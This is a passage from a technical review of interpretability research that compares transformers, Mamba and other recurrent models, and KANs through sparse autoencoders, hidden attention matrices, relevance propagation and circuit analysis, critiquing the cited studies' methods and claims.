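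A stricter test checks whether each SAE feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two models was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation, depending on the site, and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Even after rotation, only 15 to 51 percent of features at a site had a correlation above 0.5. In the small models, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.51 before rotation and from 0.27 to 0.74 after it. The rotation recovers part of the shared structure, but much of each feature's behavior still differs between the models.

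Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained separate SAEs on the Pythia seeds and compared their decoder columns, which are the feature directions. With no rotation applied, the best-matching columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. If the seeds had the same features up to a random rotation, the best match among several thousand columns in 512 dimensions should be below 0.2. McCann interprets the high similarity as evidence that decoders align while encoders do not, but this doesn't explain how decoder directions could match if the spaces are randomly rotated relative to each other. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same initial columns and moved little during training, in which case the match would not be evidence about the models. The finding needs independent replication.

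The rotation also fails to align the models' components. The small models produced almost identical outputs, but even after an extensive search over rotations, reorderings and rescalings, the largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix was at least 0.26, far above McCann's limit of 0.001 for a match. McCann also removed single components, such as attention heads, and measured how much the loss changed. The effects in one model correlated with those in another at only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann's claim that the models are the same up to a rotation is therefore too strong, because at best it partly describes their activations.

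Braun and colleagues' theorem may explain why a rotation works as well as it does, since a preference for small weights can remove the stretching that a general invertible matrix allows. But McCann fitted only rotations, so a general linear map might have aligned the features better.

The same procedure would work for a transformer and a Mamba model if their residual streams had equal width and both models split text into the same tokens. McCann compared only models of the same architecture, but the result provides a control for matching features between transformers and Mamba models. An SAE that fails to transfer from a transformer to a Mamba model may fail just as badly between two copies of the transformer, so only a failure worse than that could be due to the architecture.

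### Measurements that depend on the axes

A measurement meant to describe what a model computes should not change when the model is rewritten in other coordinates without changing its outputs. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tested this requirement on parallel analysis, a method for counting how many directions in a set of activations carry real structure. The method measures the variance along each principal direction, then shuffles each coordinate separately across tokens to destroy the correlations between coordinates. It keeps only the directions whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

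Suppose the activations vary along a single direction with variance 4. If this direction is the first coordinate, shuffling changes nothing important. The shuffled data also have a largest variance of 4, and the method counts no structured directions. If we rotate the same data by 45 degrees, the covariance matrix changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

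The largest variance is still 4. But shuffling now removes the off-diagonal entries, so with enough tokens the largest variance in the shuffled data is about 2, and the method counts one direction.

Karasan applied rotations of this kind to the residual streams of five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and adjusted the weights so that the outputs stayed the same. Five rotations per model and three collections of questions gave 75 comparisons. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79 percent of the texts.

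The counts contributed to a score used to decide whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. In the median comparison, the rotation changed this decision for 26 percent of the texts. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles but no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. In a simpler version that only subtracts the mean from the activations, the rotation left the variances of the data unchanged, as in the example, but changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

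Karasan also built two scores from the inner products between activation vectors, which rotations preserve. Rotation changed these scores by less than one part in ten million. Removing the dependence on the axes did not clearly make them worse at distinguishing texts with and without evidence. Given one text of each kind, they ranked the right one higher in about 71 and 70 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for the original score. However, none of these scores consistently beat the probability that the model assigned to the answer.

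A comparison between architectures has to meet this requirement for both models, and the two models may allow different changes of coordinates. Four of Karasan's models use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean and therefore allows every rotation of the residual stream. Pythia uses layer normalization, which allows only rotations that fix the direction $(1,\dots,1)$. A score that singles out this direction could be well defined for Pythia and arbitrary for the other four.

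A similarity score based on inner products is well defined for comparing the residual streams of a transformer and a Mamba model, but not for comparing the transformer's keys with a Mamba-1 state. The coordinates of a softmax head's keys and of a Mamba-1 state can be rescaled without changing the model's output, but rescaling them changes their inner products.

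## Trained recurrent models analysed in attention form

A trained Mamba layer has an exact table of token-to-token weights, but the proof of this doesn't show whether the table helps anyone understand the model. Since 2024, researchers have computed such tables for real models and tested whether they identify the parts of an input that matter to the output. Others have tried to interpret the model's recurrent state directly.

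### Hidden attention matrices

In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) unrolled the recurrence of trained Mamba-1 layers to get the table $M$ of token-to-token weights. They call it a hidden attention matrix because the model never computes it when it runs. They run the model on an input, record the decays and the vectors $B$ and $C$ at every step, and multiply them out. This requires no retraining and is exact for the SSM itself.

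A transformer layer has one attention matrix per head. A Mamba-1 layer has one per channel, and each is a sum of $N$ matrices, one for each coordinate of the state. Ali and colleagues compare two small image classifiers, a transformer with 3 heads and a Mamba model with 384 channels, so the Mamba layer has 128 times as many attention matrices. Counting the $N$ matrices in each channel separately, with the usual $N=16$, gives about 2,000 times as many, which is the source of their claim that Mamba has three orders of magnitude more.

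There is less to understand in the 6,144 tables than their number suggests, because all channels of a Mamba-1 layer share $B$ and $C$ and differ only in their decays and step sizes. The entries of $C$ and $B$ give 16 tables of products $c_{t,n}b_{s,n}$, and each of these is multiplied by 384 different patterns of decay and step size, one per channel. The three transformer heads, by contrast, each have their own queries and keys.

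Each layer has thousands of tables, too many to inspect individually, so Ali and colleagues combine them using attention rollout, a technique for transformers. They average the tables over all channels of a layer, add the identity matrix to account for the skip connection, and multiply the resulting matrices across layers. An image classifier of this kind cuts the image into patches, treats them as tokens and predicts the class from one extra token, so that token's row in the final matrix gives a heatmap over the patches. In a variant that explains one class, they multiply the averaged table by the averaged gradient of the class score at the block's output and keep only the positive entries.

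This procedure loses some of the information in the exact tables. Hidden attention weights can be negative, unlike softmax weights. If a token has a weight of 2 in one channel and −2 in another, the average is 0, although the token affects both channels. The heatmap also depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubling the output of a layer's SSM and halving the matrix applied to it leaves the model's function unchanged. But it doubles the entries in the layer's table relative to the identity matrix, which changes the heatmap.

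### Tests against transformers

Ali and colleagues tested the heatmaps on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They blacked out between 10 and 90 percent of each image and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. If a heatmap is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. They also measured how well the heatmap overlaps with the outline of the object.

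| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better): transformer / Mamba | Least relevant first (higher is better): transformer / Mamba | Overlap with object (higher is better): transformer / Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention tables | 20.7 / 17.3 | 40.8 / 34.0 | 36.9 / 45.1 |
| Attention rollout | 20.6 / 18.8 | 43.5 / 41.9 | 47.9 / 51.5 |
| Attribution with gradients | 15.4 / 16.6 | 48.1 / 39.6 | 60.6 / 54.2 |

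Ali and colleagues state that they do not mean these numbers to show that one model is more explainable than the other. They also suggest that Mamba may score low when the least relevant pixels are masked first because it is more sensitive to blacked-out patches. This would lower its accuracy in both masking tests, whatever the quality of the heatmap. The results do show that Mamba's hidden tables are about as useful as a transformer's for locating what a classifier relies on.

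On film reviews, explanations for a Mamba model with 130 million parameters did about as well as explanations for BERT, an older transformer. When plotted, the two architectures' tables of attention weights look alike, and long-range influence appears mainly in deeper layers. But Ali and colleagues took absolute values of the Mamba weights and rescaled them for these plots, which hides the negative weights that softmax attention cannot have.

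They also claim to prove that one Mamba channel can express every function a transformer head can. Their proof omits the softmax, which they say only normalizes, so the proof covers only linear attention. The claim is false for softmax attention, because even with scalar queries and keys, the softmax can produce matrices whose rank exceeds any fixed state size.

### Whether attention weights explain a transformer

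Comparing these models with transformers is worthwhile only if attention tables explain transformers. Jain and Wallace rejected attention as an explanation in their 2019 paper, *Attention is not Explanation*, and the dispute has continued since.

A table of attention weights can mislead. If a head puts 90 percent of its weight on a token whose value vector is zero, that token contributes nothing to the output. If two tokens have the same value vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights don't show which token mattered more. In deeper layers, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so a weight on position 5 does not measure attention to the fifth token alone.

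However, the weights are a real part of the computation. Multiplying them by the value vectors gives the exact contribution of each position to the head's output. They don't show how those contributions affect the rest of the network. The results for the transformer above fit this view: its plain tables reach an overlap of 36.9 with the object, and the method that adds gradients reaches 60.6. Mamba does better than the transformer on plain tables, but that method works poorly for both models.

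### Adding the rest of the block

The hidden tables of 2024 cover only the SSM. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend them to other parts of the Mamba block by multiplying more matrices onto $M$:

$$H=G\,M\,Z\,F$$

$F$ is the short convolution written as a matrix. The SiLU after the convolution multiplies each number $x$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, and the diagonal matrix $Z$ contains the recorded values of these factors. $G$ contains the gate values. For Mamba-2, another diagonal matrix contains the normalization divisors, fixed at their observed values.

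The convolution alone can greatly change how much each token appears to contribute. In the example with one shared decay, the last token had weights of 0.25, 1 and 3 on the values 2, 3 and 1, and the output was 6.5. If these values came from a convolution that averages each position with the one before it, applied to the inputs 4, 2 and 0, the weights on the original inputs are 0.625, 2 and 1.5. The output is still $2.5+4+0=6.5$, but token 3 contributes 3 in the SSM's table and nothing in the extended table, because its value came entirely from the token before it. If the gate at the last position is 0.1, all three weights shrink to a tenth of their size.

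Zimerman and colleagues apply the same method to four other recurrent families, Griffin, RWKV, RetNet and HGRN. All four combine a linear recurrence with a gate, and Griffin and RWKV also have a short filter. The resulting formulation leaves out constant terms and the linear maps that mix channels without mixing tokens, although Zimerman and colleagues describe it as a formulation of the entire layer. For RWKV, it also leaves out a step that mixes neighboring tokens in the values. The omitted linear maps determine which information enters which channel, so a large part of the layer's computation takes place outside $H$.

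The extension clearly improved the heatmaps. With the gradient-based method, the score for removing the most relevant pixels first fell from 16.6 to 11.4, and the score for removing the least relevant first rose from 39.6 to 51.3. Both are better than the transformer's scores. To find out which parts matter, Zimerman and colleagues left them out one at a time and measured the overlap with the object:

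| Parts included | Overlap with object |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5 |
| All except SiLU | 62.4 |
| All except the gate | 55.8 |
| SSM only | 53.2 |
| All except the convolution | 50.6 |
| All except the SSM | 26.0 |

The SSM is the most important part, but it does not account for the whole result. Adding the gate and SiLU without the convolution makes the heatmap worse than using the SSM alone, so a table that includes more components does not always produce a better heatmap.

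The gains were smaller on text. Zimerman and colleagues tested Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on science questions. When they restored the words of a prompt in order of relevance, the score improved by about 2 percent over the 2024 method. When they deleted the least relevant words first, the error in the models' output fell by 10 to 13 percent.

They also used the attributions to write better prompts. On Snarks, a test of recognizing sarcasm, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 44.5 percent with ordinary prompts, 53.1 percent with the 2024 attributions and 56.2 percent with the new ones. The attributions came from a smaller Mamba model, so this shows that they select helpful words but doesn't show that they describe how the larger model works.

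### Relevance that does not add up

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) distrust explanations based on attention, and in *MambaLRP* they use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead. LRP works backwards from the output score, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The shares must always add up to the same total, a rule called conservation. Multiplying each input by its gradient satisfies this rule for a linear function without a constant term, but breaks it in three places in Mamba.

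For SiLU, gradient times input gives $y+x^2\sigma'(x)$ instead of the output $y$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At $x=1$ this is 0.93, while the output is 0.73. For the gate, gradient times input gives twice the output. If the SSM's output is $2x$ and the gate is $3x$, their product is $6x^2$, but gradient times input gives $12x^2$. In the SSM, $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the input, so the gradient also includes the effect of changing them, and the inputs' shares no longer add up to the output.

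Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repair the rules by treating the sigmoid in SiLU and $A$, $B$ and $C$ in the SSM as constants, and by giving each factor of the gate half of the relevance. With $A$, $B$ and $C$ fixed, the SSM is the linear map $M$, so their rule for it distributes relevance using exactly the hidden attention weights of Ali and colleagues. The two methods agree on the core layer but differ in how they handle everything around it. MambaLRP keeps each channel separate and preserves its sign, while the attention methods average the channels first.

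Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared methods by removing inputs in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and taking the difference between the areas under the two curves. Higher scores are better. On ImageNet, MambaLRP scored 4.72, compared with 2.68 for the gradient-based attention method of Ali and colleagues, 2.43 for attention rollout and −0.02 for plain gradient times input. On film reviews with the 130-million-parameter Mamba, MambaLRP scored 1.98 and the gradient-based attention method scored 1.19.

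Removing the repairs one at a time shows how much the score depends on rewriting the core layer. On ImageNet, the score fell from 4.72 to 4.62 without the SiLU repair, to 4.02 without the gate repair and to 0.14 without the SSM repair. This is good evidence that the hidden attention weights describe something the model really does, even if averaged tables are a poor way to use them.

It is not clear whether MambaLRP or the extended attention tables are better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared MambaLRP only with the 2024 tables. Zimerman and colleagues compared it with the extended tables, but they measured how well the heatmaps overlapped with the object. MambaLRP scored 50.0 and the extended tables 62.5. Heatmaps that fill in the object score higher on this measure, whether or not the model uses all of it. In one photograph, MambaLRP revealed that the classifier relied on a Chinese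 watermark. Marking that watermark would lower a heatmap's overlap score, even though the model used it.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared heatmaps from three kinds of image classifier with recordings of where people look. Vision Mamba's maps matched human gaze well on medical images. On natural images, they covered the same regions as the gaze but had almost no linear correlation with it. The same objection applies here, because the researchers used MambaLRP for Mamba and other methods for the other architectures, so differences between the classifiers may come from the methods.

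Conservation excludes some rules but leaves more than one. Suppose the SSM's output is 3 and comes entirely from earlier tokens, and the current token sets the gate to 2, making the product 6. The extended tables treat the gate as a fixed multiplier and credit all 6 to the earlier tokens. MambaLRP credits 3 to the earlier tokens and 3 to the current one. Both attributions sum to 6, and we can't choose between them by removing one factor, because setting either to zero removes all 6. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer the equal split because it did better in their masking tests.

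### What the tables leave unexplained

A table of weights describes one input, because the decays and the vectors $B$ and $C$ change with the text. The table shows that a token had a large weight at a later position, but the reason lies in the functions that compute the queries, keys and step sizes, which the rewriting does not change. The rewriting also does not show what information the token passed on. Researchers have the same difficulty with transformers, where knowing where a head attends is only the first step in finding a circuit.

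The exact weights also do not predict the effect of skipping a token, because each token weakens the ones before it. Treating $A$, $B$ and $C$ as constants leaves this kind of effect out of the explanation.

These limits matter when researchers use attention weights to explain a model's failure. *LaTIM* (2025) breaks down Mamba's computation by token, using either an exact method or an approximate one with a small error, and applies this to copying, translation and retrieval. It suggests that Mamba's difficulty with recall in long texts may come from a sparse and decaying focus on the relevant tokens. This may be right, but a small weight on an early token does not show whether the layer was unable to retain the token or had not learned to. Lindqvist and Orvieto's training experiments with linear attention suggest that a failure to learn explains at least part of the gap.

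A trained Mamba does use long-range information. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues asked the 130-million-parameter model to summarise 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The tokens most relevant to the next word were mostly among the last few, but some came from far back in the text. For instance, when the model wrote that an album came out in 1972, MambaLRP traced the year to dates much earlier in the text.

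### Learned atoms for the state

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studies the state directly. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, each head's state is a matrix, and every token writes a rank-1 matrix to it, the outer product of a key and a value. Young's SAE learns rank-1 matrices of the same shape as these writes, called atoms, which need only 256 numbers each. An ordinary SAE would flatten the state and learn directions of 16,384 numbers each.

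The training data were states that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with Gated DeltaNet layers, produced on 5,000 passages of web text. In the head that Young studied most closely, 316 of 2,048 atoms were active on held-out text. One is active at punctuation next to list numbers, and another on pieces of newly introduced names.

Besides measuring reconstruction, Young tested the atoms by substituting them for the model's writes. At positions where an atom was active, Young removed the model's write, inserted the atom at its measured strength, and let the model continue. Young then measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original ones (the KL divergence) and compared this with the effects of deleting the write and of inserting a random atom. In Gated DeltaNet, the learned atom changed the predictions less than deletion did at 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions. In a Mamba-2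 model with 370 million parameters, the figure was 88.1 percent of 2,500 positions.

| Layer tested | Median change with atom | With write deleted | With random atom | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

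Elsewhere, Young reports changes below 0.001 for single atoms, so the units of these medians are uncertain and only comparisons within a row are safe to use.

Doing better than deletion is a weak test, and in layers 1 and 17 the median change with the atom is still more than 70 percent of the change from deleting the write. The atoms also resemble the writes less than the success rate suggests. At the main head, the better-aligned atoms have a typical cosine similarity of 0.26 with the nearest write. Even when scaled optimally, a matrix with this similarity accounts for less than 7 percent of the write's squared size. One reason may be that the SAE learns to reconstruct the whole state, including what earlier tokens wrote, so an active atom need not describe the current write.

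The success also does not depend on training the atoms as rank-1 matrices. When Young trained an ordinary SAE on flattened states and reduced each of its directions to the closest rank-1 matrix, the resulting atoms did better than deletion at 91.4 percent of positions in layer 9, compared with 91.2 percent for atoms trained as rank-1 matrices. In Mamba-2, the atoms trained as rank-1 matrices did better, at 82.9 percent compared with 76.3 percent.

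Young attributes the weaker alignment of atoms with writes in Mamba-2 to the model's write rule, but the cause could instead be that the atoms have the wrong shape. Young describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal and gives the atoms that shape. But Dao and Gu's recurrence adds the outer product of a key and a value, and *FG²-GDN* (2026) lists the Mamba-2 update in the same way, so Mamba-2's writes also have rank 1.

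Young openly reports four failures:

- A formula that predicts how an atom changes the score of a given next token works almost perfectly at one head of Gated DeltaNet ($R^2=0.98$), but in Mamba-2 and in a larger Qwen model it is worse than predicting the average.
- In that larger model, with 4 billion parameters, atoms did better than deletion in only 48 percent of cases, even though the SAE reconstructed the states more accurately than in the small model.
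- Atoms of rank 2 brought almost no improvement.
- An attempt to steer the text that Mamba-2 generates had no effect in 3,600 trials.

In an ablation on RWKV-7, atoms did better than deletion at only 45.3 percent of positions, which is hard to reconcile with Young's conclusion that the test also succeeds on that model.

Steering did work in Gated DeltaNet, but almost only for tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. Young wrote a chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of a normal write. Tokens in that range then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Over all 1,200 trials, the rate rose only from 8.3 to 25 percent. The direction came from the model's output weights, not from a learned atom, so the experiment shows that one can control the state but does not test whether the atoms are meaningful.

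The weakest point is that the SAE's atoms vary between training runs. When Young retrained the SAE from other random seeds, fewer than 1 percent of the atoms had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.9). The model and its states were the same each time, so the disagreement must come from the SAE. McCann's comparisons, by contrast, involved different models, whose internal vectors could be rotated relative to each other. An atom can be a usable substitute for a write without being a unit of the model's own computation. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in one small network.

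### One entry per token or one sum

There is a common-sense argument that softmax attention is easier to interpret than recurrent states, whatever tools researchers develop for the latter. A softmax layer caches a separate key and value for each token, so its memory is already divided into meaningful parts, whereas a recurrent layer adds the contributions of all tokens into one state, where they overlap.

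The argument has a precise core. Let the rows of $K$ and $V$ be the keys and values of all tokens so far. The state of a linear attention layer is $K^\top V$, and for any rotation $O$ that mixes the rows,

$$(OK)^\top(OV)=K^\top V$$

The keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with the values 3 and 4 give the state $(3,4)$. Rotating the pairs by 45 degrees gives the keys $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ with the values $7/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, and leaves the state unchanged. The query $(1,2)$ therefore returns 11 in both cases, but the original pairs contribute 3 and 8, while the rotated pairs contribute 10.5 and 0.5. A softmax layer would give different outputs for the two sets because it applies the exponential to each score separately. The softmax thus makes individual tokens special in the way that ReLU makes individual neurons special. Because the layers compute different things, rewriting them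 in another form does not remove this difference.

In practice the advantage is smaller. The SSM's state alone does not determine each token's contribution, but hidden attention matrices, built from recorded keys and values, give it exactly, as the cache does for a softmax head.

Storing keys and values separately for each token also doesn't separate concepts, because in deeper layers a cached key or value can combine many features, some of which came from other tokens. Separate storage is therefore not enough to make softmax attention interpretable, and researchers still have to break attention into simpler parts. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, describes training a much wider attention layer to imitate an existing one, in the hope that each of its many heads would do one understandable thing. Some of the resulting heads were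 interpretable.

The single state has the advantage of being a bottleneck. Apart from the short convolution, everything that a recurrent head passes from earlier tokens to later ones goes through it. Researchers value the residual stream for a similar reason, because everything that one layer passes to the next must be there. A Gated DeltaNet head in Young's experiments stores 16,384 numbers for a text of any length. A softmax head with keys and values of the same dimensions stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache is larger for any text longer than 64 tokens and contains about 2.1 million numbers after 8,192. The cache is the better place to find out which token a piece of information came from, but a state of fixed size gives researchers less to search when they want to know whether a layer has kept the information at all, provided that they can learn to read it.

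## Separately trained models of different architectures compared

Rewriting a trained model in an equivalent form preserves the solution that training found, but someone choosing between Mamba and a transformer, or between a KAN and an MLP, trains a new model, which may learn a different solution. Comparing separately trained models can show what each architecture tends to learn, as long as differences in size, depth, surrounding components or training settings do not explain the result.

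### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared two small language models. Pythia-160M is a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130m is a Mamba model with 24. Both have a residual stream of 768 numbers, split text into the same tokens and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile.

Mamba has no close counterpart to an MLP neuron, and residual streams can differ by a rotation even between two seeds of one transformer. Wang and colleagues therefore compared when features are active, not where they point. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every block of both models. For each Pythia feature $i$, they then searched all layers of Mamba for the feature $j$ whose activations match best:

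$$\rho_i=\max_j\;\mathrm{corr}(v_i,v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ list the two features' activations on one million tokens. The best of several hundred thousand correlations will be fairly high by chance, so the researchers also measured how well features match in simpler cases:

| Features | Searched for in | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia | a second Pythia, trained from another seed | 0.725 |
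| Pythia | the same Pythia, with newly trained SAEs | 0.806 |
| Pythia | a random SAE with the same size and sparsity as Mamba's | below 0.196 in 99% of cases |
| Pythia's neurons, without SAEs | Mamba's activations after SiLU | 0.291 |

Retraining only the SAEs lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. A new model seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. For over 60 percent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia, differing by less than 0.05. The gap between Mamba and the second Pythia stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 when the researchers changed the text, the type of SAE or its sparsity, or used models with 2.8 billion parameters.

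The 0.044 gap does not isolate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search for matches to Pythia's features had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia, which favors Mamba. The gap disappears when the search runs in the opposite direction. Mamba's features had an average best correlation of 0.74 in Pythia, higher than the 0.725 between two Pythias. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which are easy to match. The right baseline for this direction would be a second Mamba, but their only same-architecture comparison was between two Pythias.

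They also included RWKV, another recurrent model. Mamba's features matched at 0.71 in RWKV and 0.74 in Pythia, a transformer. If recurrence shaped the features strongly, the match with RWKV should be the higher of the two. RWKV's features matched less well in both other models, at 0.49 in Pythia and 0.55 in Mamba. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) caution that RWKV's lower scores may come from how its SAEs were trained.

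Many of the best matches are also the least informative. Correlations close to 1 come mostly from features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Both models receive the same tokens, so these features can match without any similarity in how the models process them. The random SAE doesn't control for this, but SAEs trained on the activations of an untrained Mamba might, because that model receives the tokens but has learned nothing about them.

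More complex features had lower correlations, both across architectures and between seeds. Two features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, so a low correlation doesn't show that a feature is missing from the other model. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. They used GPT-4o to rate the features' complexity, but its ratings explained only 29 percent of the variance in human ratings of 64 features, so the link between complexity and correlation is uncertain.

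### The same induction algorithm, one position later

Features can match even if the models compute them differently, so Wang and colleagues also looked for a circuit. They chose the one for induction, where the model should predict B after a text of the form A B … A. In transformers, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. A head in a later layer uses this information to attend from the second A to B, and raises B's score.

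To find the corresponding parts of Mamba, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the changed value may influence the output only along chosen paths. They replaced one value at a time with its value from a text with a different A or B, and measured how much the score of B fell. Replacing the state just before the second A had by far the largest effect in layer 17 of the 24. They then traced where that state got its information, using random sequences with 8 to 128 tokens between the two A's:

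| Value replaced in layer 17 | Fall in the score of B |
|---|---|
| State just before the second A | 8.1 to 10.2 |
| Input to the state at the position of B | at most 0.01 |
| Input to the state one position after B | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| Input to the convolution at A, with A changed | 8.3 to 11.4 |
| Input to the convolution at B, with B changed | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| Input to the convolution one position after B | no consistent fall, changes below 0.3 |

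Mamba writes the pair to its state at the token after B, one step late. Wang and colleagues call this delay "off by one". They also found it in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Information about each name entered the state at the token after it.

The table also shows that the short convolution in layer 17 carries the information from the tokens at A and B forward. Changing the convolution's inputs at A and B lowered the score, but changing its input at the position after B did not. If earlier layers had already moved the information to that position, the second change would have lowered the score too. The convolution lies outside structured state-space duality, so the delay is not evidence of a difference between recurrence and attention. A linear attention layer with the same convolution could do the same thing, and so could a softmax layer with a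 convolution added before its keys and values.

However, the convolution allows the delay but does not require it. It covers four positions, so at the position of B it already receives both A and B, and the layer could write the pair there. Wang and colleagues say they do not know why the layer writes it later. They did not test a Mamba without a convolution or a transformer with one. Those tests would show whether the delay depends on the convolution. Mamba-3 has no short convolution, but it would be an imperfect test because its recurrence also writes the previous token's input.

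Because of the delay, a plot of the SSM's hidden attention matrix alone can highlight the irrelevant token after B. Including the convolution in the matrix moves part of this weight back to A and B.

Much of the agreement between the two algorithms comes from the task, because any model that solves it with a single lookup has to store B so that A can retrieve it. This makes the shared algorithm weaker evidence that the models are similar. The implementations also differ in depth: the transformer needs two attention layers because the second head uses the first head's output, while Mamba combines and stores the pair within one block. The evidence comes from one trained Mamba, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify how similar the circuits are.

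### A similarity of 99.98 percent

A more recent comparison reports much stronger agreement. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched 12,288 features from the middle of Mamba-130m with 32,768 from the middle of Pythia-70m on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They ignored the strength of activations and recorded only whether each feature was active. Their score, the Jaccard similarity, is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is:

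$$J(m,p)=\frac{|m\cap p|}{|m\cup p|}$$

A Mamba feature counts as aligned if its best match in Pythia scores above 0.35. All but three of the 12,288 features (99.98 percent) passed.

The scores do not support this conclusion. All of them lie between 0.234 and 0.412, and Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after examining this range. With a threshold of 0.42, no features would have counted as aligned. Even at the top score, two features that are active equally often would share only 58 percent of their active tokens. If both models had a comma feature, for example, that pair should score close to 1. Wang and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 for more than a quarter of Pythia's features, so the absence of any high score here suggests a problem with the SAEs or the metric.

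One possible cause is that some features are active almost everywhere. A Pythia feature that is active on every token has a Jaccard score of 0.38 with any Mamba feature active on 38 percent of tokens, whatever the Mamba feature represents. A few such features in Pythia's dictionary could give thousands of unrelated Mamba features a similar score. For rare features, though, a score of 0.35 would be far above chance. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often the features are active, and they leave a random baseline to future work.

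Their main example points to the same problem. It pairs a Pythia feature for the line break after "5:00" in tables with a Mamba feature that is also active on slashes in web addresses, on hyphens and on capitals in foreign words. The pair's score is 0.324, so the Mamba feature can be active on at most $1/0.324\approx3.1$ times as many tokens as the Pythia feature. Such a small ratio is hard to believe if the Pythia feature is limited to one kind of line break. More likely, the descriptions cover only the strongest activations, and both features are weakly active on many other tokens.

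Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting in a single feature, but they concede that Mamba's smaller SAE could have the same effect. The 99.98 percent figure therefore adds nothing to the evidence from *Towards Universality*, which is much better controlled.

Researchers could attribute a difference to the sequence layer only if they trained several seeds of both architectures on the same data in the same order, with equal depth and width and similar prediction loss. Either both models or neither should have a short convolution and a gate. The SAEs would need the same size, sparsity and reconstruction quality, and the difference would have to exceed the differences between seeds within each architecture. Comparisons of published models such as Pythia and Mamba meet only some of these conditions.

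### How a KAN becomes readable

The case for KANs rests on a different kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues show how a person can recover a formula from a trained network, using $f(x,y)=e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$ as their example. They start with a KAN that has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, and therefore 15 edge functions. Training it in the ordinary way isn't enough. They add a penalty for every layer,

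$$\sum_{i,j}|\phi_{ji}|_1\;-\;\sum_{i,j}p_{ji}\log p_{ji},\qquad p_{ji}=\frac{|\phi_{ji}|_1}{\sum_{i,j}|\phi_{ji}|_1}$$

where $|\phi_{ji}|_1$ is the average size of an edge function's output on the data. The first term makes the functions small. The second is an entropy, which is low when a few edges do most of the work. For example, two edges of size 1 have the same total as one of size 2 and one of size 0, but their entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. Liu and colleagues found that the first term alone did not make the network sparse enough.

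Next, the user removes every hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing edge function is smaller than 0.01. One hidden node and three edges remain, and the plots of the edges look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user then replaces each curve with a named function $f$, fitting the four constants in $c\,f(ax+b)+d$, and continues training only these constants. When the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the program prints $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

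Most of this simplification comes from the penalty and the pruning. The architecture's contribution is that a single remaining edge can display a whole sine, whereas a ReLU network would need many neurons to approximate it. This helps only if the target is made of sums and one-variable functions. A KAN can compute the product $xy$ exactly as

$$xy=\tfrac12(x+y)^2-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$$

with two hidden nodes, but its plots show straight lines and parabolas. The reader still has to do the algebra to recognize a multiplication.

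The example also doesn't show that the curves have to be on the edges. An MLP whose neurons have learned activation functions could have the same three curves, with one neuron computing $\sin(\pi x)$, another computing $y^2$, and a third applying the exponential to their sum. A fair test of readability would give such an MLP the same penalty, pruning and symbolic fitting as the KAN.

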